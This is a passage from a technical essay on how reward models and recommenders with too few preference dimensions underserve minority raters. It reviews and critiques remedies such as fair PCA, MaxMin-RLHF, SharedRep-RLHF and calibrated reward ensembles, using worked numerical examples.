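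They sorted raters by DeepCoNN's error for each one and measured how much the new model reduced that error. The average error was between 0.67 and 0.97 points on a scale from 1 to 5, and positive numbers in the table are improvements:

| Data | Best-served 10% | Next 40% | Next 40% | Worst-served 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon videos | −0.004 | +0.026 | +0.027 | −0.031 |
| Amazon music | +0.004 | +0.018 | +0.011 | −0.017 |
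| BeerAdvocate | +0.012 | +0.012 | +0.006 | −0.012 |

The middle 80% of raters gained a little on every dataset, and the changes for the best-served 10% were too small to distinguish from zero. The worst-served 10% lost on every dataset. Li and colleagues call this loss "collateral damage" to people who are already hard to satisfy.

The way they tuned the model helps to explain this. They chose the strength of the new component using a weighted average of the gains in the four groups. The weights of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1 are the groups' shares of the population, so the score is the ordinary average over raters, which can rise even when the worst-served group loses.

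The losses may also be understated. When Li and colleagues simply retrained a matrix factorization model, very high rater errors tended to fall and very low ones tended to rise, because part of each error was due to chance. The worst-served group's errors should therefore have fallen slightly even if the new component had no effect.

Some methods treat a high prediction error as a sign of unusual taste, although inconsistent scoring or a lack of reviews can also cause it. Li's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Metric Optimization and Mainstream Bias Mitigation in Recommender Systems*, compares several measures of how mainstream a rater is and finds recommendation accuracy the most useful for deciding whom to give more weight in training. That measure suits the aim of improving recommendations for people who get poor ones, but it doesn't identify raters with rare preferences.

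### What usage data can reveal

To show that too few dimensions cause a minority rater's poor results, an experiment must change only $K$ and report the error for each rater. Ohsaka and Togashi varied $K$ but did not report errors for minority raters. Li and colleagues reported errors by group, but their test was not designed to measure the effect of $K$. The majority–minority theorem shows how truncation could cause the harm, but observing a deployed system at one value of $K$ can't show that truncation is the cause.

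Community Notes would allow a more direct test, because X publishes its code and ratings. A researcher could refit the model with two factors, with and without the filter on raters, and count the notes whose status changes. The researcher could also check whether the removed raters disagree with the outcome consistently, which would suggest real preferences, or erratically. But the results could not establish which version is right, because nobody has an independent record of how helpful each note is, and X provides no demographic or political information about its raters.

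The people a system serves worst may also be missing from its data. Community Notes raters volunteer, and X's procedure excludes those who have rated fewer than ten notes, about 29% of everyone enrolled. Ohsaka and Togashi kept only Epinions raters with more than 20 interactions, and Li and colleagues evaluated only raters with at least three ratings in the training data. Li and colleagues warn that people who get poor recommendations may stop using the service, and those who leave early would rarely pass these thresholds. If a recommender never shows a niche item, it also gets no data on who would have liked it.

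Outside researchers can't run even these limited checks on most platforms. Meta bases its version of Community Notes on X's open-source algorithm, and TikTok has a similar feature, but Truong and colleagues point out that neither company gives access to its data or algorithm.

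## Remedies: weighting small groups, fairer subspaces and room outside the basis

When a reward model has too few directions for its raters, a remedy that keeps the number of directions $K$ fixed can only move error from one group to another. Removing the error requires more directions, more data or better-chosen comparisons. Some remedies, such as fair PCA and worst-group training, also require the developer to know which raters belong together, which is hard to find out when the minority is defined by its preferences.

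### Fair PCA

A shared basis can serve groups unequally even when they have equal numbers. In *The Price of Fair PCA*, Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues (2018) used ordinary PCA to compress 1,764-pixel photographs of faces into a few dimensions. Women's faces had a larger reconstruction error (the squared distance between the original and the compressed version). At 20 dimensions, the gap between women and men was as much as 10% of the total error. The gap remained when the researchers sampled 1,000 faces with women and men equally likely to be drawn.

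This can happen with raters under the squared-weight rule. Suppose 50 raters each put a weight of 1 on detail, and another 50 divide evenly among five unrelated tastes, each rater putting a weight of 1 on one taste. The squared weights total 50 for detail and 10 for each of the other tastes, so a model with $K=1$ keeps detail and loses all of the second group's preferences.

A single direction could never have served that second group well, though. Even a basis fitted to those 50 raters alone would keep one of their five tastes and lose 80% of their squared length. Samadi and colleagues therefore measure a group's loss as its extra error compared with the best basis of the same size for that group alone:

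$$\text{loss}_g(V) = \frac{1}{|g|}\Big(\sum_{u\in g}\lVert\theta_u - P_V\theta_u\rVert^2 - \min_{V'}\sum_{u\in g}\lVert\theta_u - P_{V'}\theta_u\rVert^2\Big)$$

Here $P_V\theta_u$ is the projection of the rater's vector onto the span of $V$. Fair PCA chooses the $K$ directions that minimize the largest group loss. Without the subtraction, the method could give up a good fit for one group to favor another that no small basis can fit well. For two groups, Samadi and colleagues prove that the best solution gives both the same loss.

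Subtracting a group's best possible error can also hide large errors. In the example, the second group's error is 1 per rater and its best possible error is 0.8, so its loss is only 0.2. If minority raters are unusual in different ways, fair PCA treats most of their error as unavoidable. It therefore protects a small group with similar preferences much better than it protects people whose preferences nobody shares.

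The "one extra dimension" in the paper's full title comes from computing the solution efficiently. The algorithm first allows a basis to keep a fraction of a direction, which makes the problem easy to solve, and then finds a solution with at most two fractional directions. The result has the fair loss of the best $K$-dimensional basis but may use $K+1$ dimensions for two groups, or $K+k-1$ for $k$ groups.

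In the earlier disjoint example, with majority vectors $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,-1,0)$, minority vector $(0,0,2)$ and $K=2$, the algorithm can keep detail whole, shrink humour to 55% of its size and shrink formality to 11%. This uses three directions, and both groups lose 0.8 per rater. The extra dimension is useful as a proof device, but a developer whose reward model has room for a third column would do better to use all three directions at full strength, which represents everybody exactly.

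On the face data, fair PCA lowered the loss for women and raised it for men, bringing both to a level between the two original losses. The same happened with data on credit-card customers grouped by education.

### Fairness as a change of weights

Xu, Yang and Wood (2026), in *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis*, replace the strict fairness goal with a penalty. They minimise the average reconstruction error plus $\lambda$ times the largest group loss, so $\lambda=0$ gives ordinary PCA and a large $\lambda$ gives fair PCA. They prove that the solution is ordinary PCA with different group weights. If group $g$ has weight $q_g$ in the average, its new weight is

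$$w_g = \frac{q_g + \lambda\alpha_g}{1+\lambda},$$

where the $\alpha_g$ are non-negative, sum to one and can be positive only for groups that have the largest loss. The proof requires an eigengap: under the new weights, the $K$th eigenvalue must be strictly larger than the next one.

The worked example with 90 majority raters and 10 minority raters with the vector $(1,0,2)$ satisfies this condition, so the result can be checked by hand. If the minority has weight $w$, the weighted matrix is

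$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 2w \\ 0 & 1-w & 0 \\ 2w & 0 & 4w \end{pmatrix}.$$

For any $w$ below 1, the best two directions are formality and a mix of detail and humour. As $w$ rises, the mixed direction turns towards humour. At $w=0.25$ it lies exactly halfway between detail and humour, and the losses are equal. The penalty reaches this weight at $\lambda=0.2$, and increasing it further changes nothing.

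The last two columns show how often the model gives the higher reward to the response that the rater truly values more, if responses vary equally in every direction:

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Minority's weight | Loss per majority rater | Loss per minority rater | Average loss | Majority pairs ranked correctly | Minority pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.08 | 2.64 | 0.34 | 93% | 74% |
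| 0.05 | 14% | 0.20 | 1.80 | 0.36 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.2 or more | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 83% | 90% |

A penalty of 0.05 reduces the minority's loss by 0.84 and raises the average loss by only 0.02. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that, near ordinary PCA, the largest loss falls in proportion to $\lambda$, while the average error rises in proportion to $\lambda^2$. They report the same pattern in simulations and in activity-monitor data from a US health survey.

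Full equality lowers the majority's accuracy much more. At $w=0.25$, the model ranks 83% of the majority's pairs correctly instead of 93%, and there are nine times as many majority raters. The fair basis also can't represent either group's view of the trade-off between detail and humour. When one response has one more unit of detail and one less of humour, the model predicts 50% for both groups, although the true probabilities are 73% and 27%.

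Reaching 25% requires counting each minority rater three times. The reweighting baseline that Zhao and colleagues tested against PAFO multiplied the minority's loss by at most 1.3. In this example, a factor of 1.3 would cut the minority's loss only from 2.64 to 2.12.

A small penalty does not always help. In the disjoint example with 10 minority raters, the groups' directions are at right angles, and any penalty below 0.125 leaves the ordinary solution unchanged. Above 0.125, the minority's loss drops abruptly from 4 to 0.8, and the average loss doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. The eigengap condition also fails in this example. At the critical minority weight of 20%, all three directions have the same eigenvalue, so ordinary PCA with that weight could return a plane that still leaves out humour. A developer who copies the weights without checking the eigengap may get no improvement.

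Fair PCA also has to estimate each group's pattern of preferences from that group's members. In Xu and colleagues' theory, the error depends on the hardest group to estimate. With two groups, the error bound for ten raters who share a single taste is about 0.92 times the group's largest eigenvalue, up to a constant. For 1,000 such raters, it is 0.06 times that eigenvalue. These figures assume that the developer knows each rater's reward vector exactly, so the true error with a few comparisons per rater would be larger.

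### Training the chatbot for the worst-served group

A developer can represent every group accurately and still train a chatbot that favours the majority, because one chatbot must answer everyone. Chakraborty and colleagues address this second step. They show that training on a single reward leaves a gap between the reward a group gets and the reward it would get from a chatbot trained for that group alone. Their lower bound on this gap is proportional to

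$$\frac{\epsilon(1-\eta)}{\beta^2 D^2},$$

where $\epsilon$, $\eta$ and $D$ have the same meaning as in their bound on reward parameters, and $\beta$ is the price that training puts on moving away from the original chatbot. The bound concerns a single reward, so it does not rule out serving every group well with $K$ shared directions.

Their remedy, MaxMin-RLHF, first learns a separate reward for each group. If the groups are unknown, it assigns each rater to the reward model that makes that rater's choices most probable, refits the models and repeats. It then trains one chatbot $\pi$ with a worst-group objective:

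$$\max_\pi \min_u \Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\}$$

The KL term measures how far the chatbot has moved from its original version $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. At each step, training improves the chatbot for whichever group currently has the lowest reward.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on three pairs of groups with conflicting tastes, using raters simulated by GPT-4. A single reward model's accuracy for one group was 70% when the two groups were the same size and fell to 42% when the other group was ten times larger. The clustering step put every rater in the right group after four rounds. On average, the smaller group in each pair preferred the MaxMin chatbot to the original on 57% of prompts. The figure was 45% for a chatbot trained on a single reward from data with a 10:1 ratio.

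That comparison overstates the gain, because MaxMin learned its rewards from equal-sized groups. A single reward trained on equal groups reached 53%, which suggests that the objective and separate rewards contributed about 4 of the 12 points and balanced data contributed the rest. The tests also used only 50 prompts, so the standard error of a single win rate is about 7 points if each prompt counts once.

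A deeper problem is that the objective compares reward levels between groups. Adding 5 to all of a group's rewards changes none of its predicted choices, but the group may no longer appear to be the worst served. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the linear form of the reward to make groups comparable. Even then, a group with stronger preferences has a longer reward vector, so its rewards are on a larger scale.

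### Sharing directions between groups

Mukherjee and colleagues found that MaxMin-RLHF works poorly for small minorities, the groups that need it most. They repeated one of the original MaxMin-RLHF experiments, in which the majority wants positive film reviews and the minority wants short ones. The minority needed to supply about 20% of the data before its score came close to the majority's. Below that, the minority's reward model had too little data, so training the chatbot on the worst-group objective relied on a bad estimate of what the minority wanted.

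SharedRep-RLHF fits a low-rank model with the simplex constraint, as in LoRe, but for groups instead of individual raters. It then lowers each estimated reward to allow for uncertainty and trains the chatbot with the worst-group objective.

They tested it on three tasks: film reviews, maths and single-turn dialogue. The main results cover the first two, each with one majority and one minority. In the film-review task, the majority wanted short reviews, and the minority weighted positive sentiment at 70% and brevity at 30%. In the maths task, based on the GSM8K set of school problems, both groups weighted correct answers at 20%. The majority put the other 80% on brevity, and the minority put it on step-by-step explanation with guiding questions.

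The table gives the share of prompts on which the minority's true reward was higher for the trained chatbot than for one trained directly on the true rewards. Equal quality would give about 50%:

| Minority share | Film reviews: MaxMin | Film reviews: shared directions | Maths: MaxMin | Maths: shared directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21.4% | 25.3% | 19.9% | 29.7% |
| 5% | 25.2% | 26.0% | 4.9% | 25.3% |
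| 10% | 28.3% | 31.8% | 11.4% | 28.9% |
| 15% | – | – | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 31.5% | 31.7% | 22.8% |

The advertised gain of up to 20% is a rise of 20 percentage points on the maths task, from 4.9% to 25.3%. MaxMin did better on that task when the minority supplied at least 15% of the data, which fits the trade-off for a single rater.

MaxMin's maths results are also erratic. The minority's average score fell from 0.24 to 0.14 when its share of the data rose from 1% to 5%, then rose to 0.32 at 15%. More data should not make a group's reward model worse, so chance differences between training runs probably account for some of this. The printed margins of 0.002 to 0.004 are too small to reflect such differences. The results table also has no scores for the majority, so it does not show how the minority's gains affected the majority.

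### The guarantee for shared directions

The theoretical case for SharedRep-RLHF compares two error bounds. For separate models, the bound on a group's error shrinks with the number of comparisons from that group, $N_u$. For shared directions, it shrinks with the number from all groups, $N$. Ignoring constants and a regularisation term, the bounds are

$$\text{separate: } \sqrt{d/N_u} \qquad\qquad \text{shared: } \sqrt{d/N}.$$

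The second bound cannot be right in general, because a group's weights must be estimated from its own comparisons. Suppose the two shared directions are known, and a group that weights them equally supplies a single comparison. The weights that make its choice most probable put everything on the direction that most favours the chosen response. Unless the two responses differ equally along both directions, the estimate is $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$ when the truth is $(0.5,0.5)$. A million comparisons from other groups would bring the bound close to zero without correcting this estimate.

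The mistake appears in the extended version's proof. The loss sums the errors of all groups, each measured on that group's own comparisons. The proof replaces this sum with an expression for a single group measured on everybody's comparisons, which is valid only if every group has the same error. The argument supports a bound on the average error weighted by group size, so it has the same gap for small groups as the recommender guarantees.

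By a realistic estimate, sharing still reduces error when many groups use the same few directions. Suppose 100 groups supply 100 comparisons each, with $d=50$ and $K=2$. Ignoring constants, the squared error of a separate model is about $50/100=0.5$. With sharing, the weights contribute $2/100$ and the directions contribute $50\times2/10{,}000$, for a total of 0.03. The published bound gives 0.005, which is too low by a factor of six.

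The film-review and maths experiments can't confirm this benefit, because they have two groups and either 2 or 16 shared directions. Two directions are enough to represent any two reward vectors exactly, since the model can use each group's vector as one of the directions. A linear model fitted this way would return the same two vectors as separate models. The measured gains must come from something else in the training of the neural networks, perhaps layers that learn from both groups' comparisons.

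A further theorem is meant to guarantee that sharing beats separate models by a fixed amount as the data grow. It assumes that every reward function in the model's range separates the responses to some prompt by at least a minimum gap. But that range includes the reward function that is zero everywhere, so as stated, both the minimum gap and the guaranteed advantage are zero.

Mukherjee and colleagues also assume that every group's vector lies in the shared basis. This can fail when there are more groups than directions, and the worst-group objective may then behave badly. In the disjoint example, the fit drops humour and gives the minority a reward of zero for every response. If the original chatbot already gives the other groups a positive average reward, the minority is the worst-served group, and no change to the chatbot can raise its reward. The KL term penalises any change, so the best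 policy is the original chatbot, and no group benefits.

### A starting point that adapts quickly

Group-based methods help less with a new rater who has made only a few comparisons. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) proposes Meta Reward Modeling, which treats each rater as a small learning task and uses model-agnostic meta-learning. The model starts from parameters that all raters share and takes a few training steps on one rater's comparisons. An outer loop then adjusts the shared parameters so that these few steps work well for raters in general. The method also puts more emphasis on raters whose preferences are hard to learn.

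This emphasis can lower the minority's error while raising the majority's, as a toy case shows. Suppose 90 raters have a weight of $+1$ on detail and 10 have a weight of $-1$, and a few comparisons move the model halfway from the starting point to each rater's true weight. The starting point with the lowest average squared error is the mean, 0.8. After adaptation, majority raters are at 0.9 and minority raters at $-0.1$, so their errors are 0.1 and 0.9. Moving the starting point to 0 makes both errors 0.5.

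If only the starting point changes, emphasizing hard raters therefore raises accuracy for rare raters and lowers it for common ones. This helps most with very few comparisons, because more data move every rater further from the starting point. Adaptation that changes only a rater's $K$ weights cannot add a direction missing from the basis, however good the starting point is.

As with recommenders, a high error can also come from inconsistent choices. Someone who chooses at random has an expected loss of at least 0.69 per comparison under any model, and a consistent rater whose taste lies entirely outside the basis can have the same loss. Trying to fit the random rater better is wasted effort. Fair PCA avoids this for groups by subtracting the error that no basis could remove. Doing the same for an individual would require estimating how consistent their choices are, for instance from repeated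 comparisons.

### More directions or a personal remainder

The direct remedy for a missing direction is a larger $K$. In the linear approximation, each extra direction adds about $c/n$ to every rater's squared error. In the worked example, a third direction reduces each minority rater's error by 2.64 and each majority rater's by 0.08.

With $c=4$, which corresponds to nearly even choices, the average rater gains from the third direction after about 12 comparisons, but majority raters gain only after about 48. Between 12 and 48 comparisons, the extra direction helps the minority and the average rater but slightly hurts the majority. These figures leave out the error in estimating the direction itself, which is large for a small group. On real raters, Eldagla and colleagues found no gain from raising $K$ as high as 20, though their test could have missed a benefit confined to a few people.

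Alternatively, a model can keep $K$ small and give each rater a remainder that may point anywhere:

$$\theta_u = Vw_u + \delta_u, \quad \text{with a penalty on } \lVert\delta_u\rVert^2$$

This is closer to the final refitting step of the outlier-task estimators and the user-specific corrections in *APLaud* than to the personal term of Eldagla and colleagues, which stays inside the shared basis.

The penalty shrinks the rater's own noisy estimate of the remainder by a factor $s$ between 0 and 1. If the off-basis part has squared length $A$ and the noise outside the basis has total variance $B=c(d-K)/n$, the error outside the basis is

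$$(1-s)^2A + s^2B.$$

The error is smallest at $s=A/(A+B)$, where it equals $AB/(A+B)$. This is always below both $A$, the error without a remainder, and $B$, the error without a penalty. In the running example with $c=1$, $d=50$, $K=5$ and $A=1$, the error is 0.75 at 15 comparisons and 0.17 at 225.

Developers don't know each rater's $A$, so they would normally tune one penalty for everyone. Suppose 5% of raters have $A=1$ and the rest have $A=0$. At 225 comparisons, the value of $s$ that is best on average is 0.2, and the unusual raters' error falls only from 1 to 0.65. At 15 comparisons, it falls only to 0.97. Tuning for the average thus removes most of the remainder's benefit for the raters it is meant to help. Developers could instead tune the penalty for each rater on held-out comparisons from that rater, but this requires hundreds of comparisons per person.

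Real embeddings make the problem much harder. With 4,096 entries, $K=8$ and 225 comparisons at $c=4$, the noise $B$ is about 73, and even the ideal penalty removes only 1.4% of the off-basis part. A free remainder is practical only if the developer can limit it to far fewer dimensions.

### An ensemble that reproduces disagreement

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes training several complete reward functions, each with a share of the total weight, instead of describing each rater. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of reward functions that score one response higher equals the share of raters who prefer it. If 30% of raters prefer the blunt answer, reward functions with 30% of the weight should score it higher. Each reward function can then be used to train a separate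 version of the chatbot, and users can choose the version that suits them.

The method requires several raters' opinions of the same pair, but no rater identities or groups. It measures the error as the average squared difference $\varepsilon$ between the two shares. A perfect ensemble is computationally hard to find, even with one prompt and known vote shares, but an approximate one can be small. The number of rewards needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. As in an opinion poll, a modest random sample can approximate the whole group. If a developer could copy the reward functions of $k$ randomly chosen raters, the expected squared error would be at most $1/(4k)$, so with 25 rewards it would be at most 0.01.

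Such an ensemble can leave out a sizeable minority. If 10% of raters disagree with everyone else on every pair, an ensemble that ignores them gets the share of raters who prefer each response wrong by 0.1, a squared error of only 0.01. A group that makes up 2% of the population would be missing from 60% of random samples of 25 raters.

Halpern and colleagues also prove that a developer can remove extreme rewards without losing much calibration. They call a reward an outlier if it disagrees with randomly chosen raters much more often than the reward that disagrees least. With the 10% minority above, the majority's reward disagrees with a random rater 10% of the time, and the minority's 90%. Under one setting of their rule ($\beta=3$, $\varepsilon=0.01$), the threshold is 70%, so the minority's reward counts as an outlier. They want to exclude rewards that endorse behaviour most people would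 strongly reject, but their score measures only how often a reward disagrees, so the rule can also remove a reward that reflects a harmless, unusual taste.

Dropping identities also loses information. Suppose 10% of raters dissent on one question and 10% dissent on another. The vote shares are the same whether these are the same people or different ones. An ensemble with one reward that dissents only on the first question and another that dissents only on the second would be perfectly calibrated, but if the same people dissent on both, none of the rewards would describe them. Halpern and colleagues accept this limit and aim for any calibrated ensemble, because the true mixture of raters can't be determined from vote shares.

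Their training procedure adds one reward at a time. Each new reward learns the part of the vote shares that the existing ensemble gets wrong, and the procedure then readjusts all the weights. They built ensembles of eight rewards from Llama-3-8B on four datasets. Two to four rewards were enough to achieve a lower calibration error than is possible for any single reward that always predicts the same winner for a pair. Gains levelled off at about six rewards.

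That benchmark is easy to beat because it predicts only 0% or 100%. When raters split 70 to 30, a reward that always picks the majority's response has a squared error of 0.09. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict 70% and have no error on that pair. The rewards in each ensemble did rank new responses differently, and the experiment shows that a few rewards can reproduce disagreement, but it does not show that they are better calibrated than one probabilistic model.

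Three of the datasets have human annotators, averaging 3.5 to 7.6 per pair. If four raters judge each pair, a group that makes up 5% of raters has no one judging 81% of the pairs. Its disagreement therefore appears as rare single votes, which are hard to tell from mistakes.

### Comparisons that differ in more ways

A model cannot learn how much a rater values humour from responses that are equally funny. The number of comparisons needed to estimate a rater's weight on a direction to a given precision is inversely proportional to the variance of the responses along that direction. If the variance in humour is a tenth of the variance in detail, estimating the weight on humour takes ten times as many comparisons.

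More varied responses can also change which directions the basis keeps. In the disjoint example at $K=2$, the fit drops humour until the minority reaches 20 raters in 100. If the developer collects pairs with twice the variance in humour, each minority rater's weight on humour counts twice as much in the approximate loss, and the threshold falls to about 11 raters. This has the same effect as reweighting the group, but the developer doesn't need to know who belongs to it.

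The developer needs some idea of which differences matter. The Community Alignment researchers chose theirs in advance by having responses written to express opposing values, so a taste that nobody thought of would still be missing. With a fixed $K$, extra variation in humour can also push another direction out of the basis. Raters who see deliberately contrasting answers are judging pairs unlike those a chatbot would normally produce.

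### From accuracy to behaviour

Most of these remedies have been tested on errors in reward vectors, calibration or held-out accuracy. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis* (December 2025) found that a reward model's accuracy poorly predicts how the system behaves once deployed. In a small example from Chakraborty and colleagues, moving from a 2:1 to a 6:1 ratio for one pair of groups lowered the single reward model's accuracy for the smaller group from 48.8% to 45.2%, but the resulting chatbot's win rate with that group rose from 44% to 48%. With 50 prompts, this rise may be due to chance, and many of the gains that papers report may be too.

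A model can also predict a rater's choices accurately and still behave poorly for that rater. This problem is systematic and affects minority raters in particular. Suppose a rater has the vector $(1,0,2)$ and the model has only the detail direction, so it represents the rater as $(1,0,0)$. If the test pairs vary ten times as much in detail as in humour, measured by standard deviation, the model ranks about 94% of this rater's pairs correctly even though it ignores humour, because humour rarely decides them.

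A chatbot trained on that reward can change its answers in any direction, but the reward model pushes it towards more detail and never towards humour. For a change of a given size, this gives the rater 45% of the reward that the best change would. Held-out accuracy looks excellent because the test pairs don't vary in all the ways that the chatbot's answers can change during training.

A gain of a few points in minority accuracy, such as the 4.8 points that PAFO adds to P-RLHF on the simulated DSP raters, may therefore improve the chatbot's answers a lot or not at all. The evidence for SharedRep-RLHF is better because Mukherjee and colleagues scored the responses that the trained chatbots wrote, but they represented the minority with a scoring formula they chose. A convincing test of any of these remedies would have real raters with uncommon preferences compare the chatbot's answers before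 and after the change.
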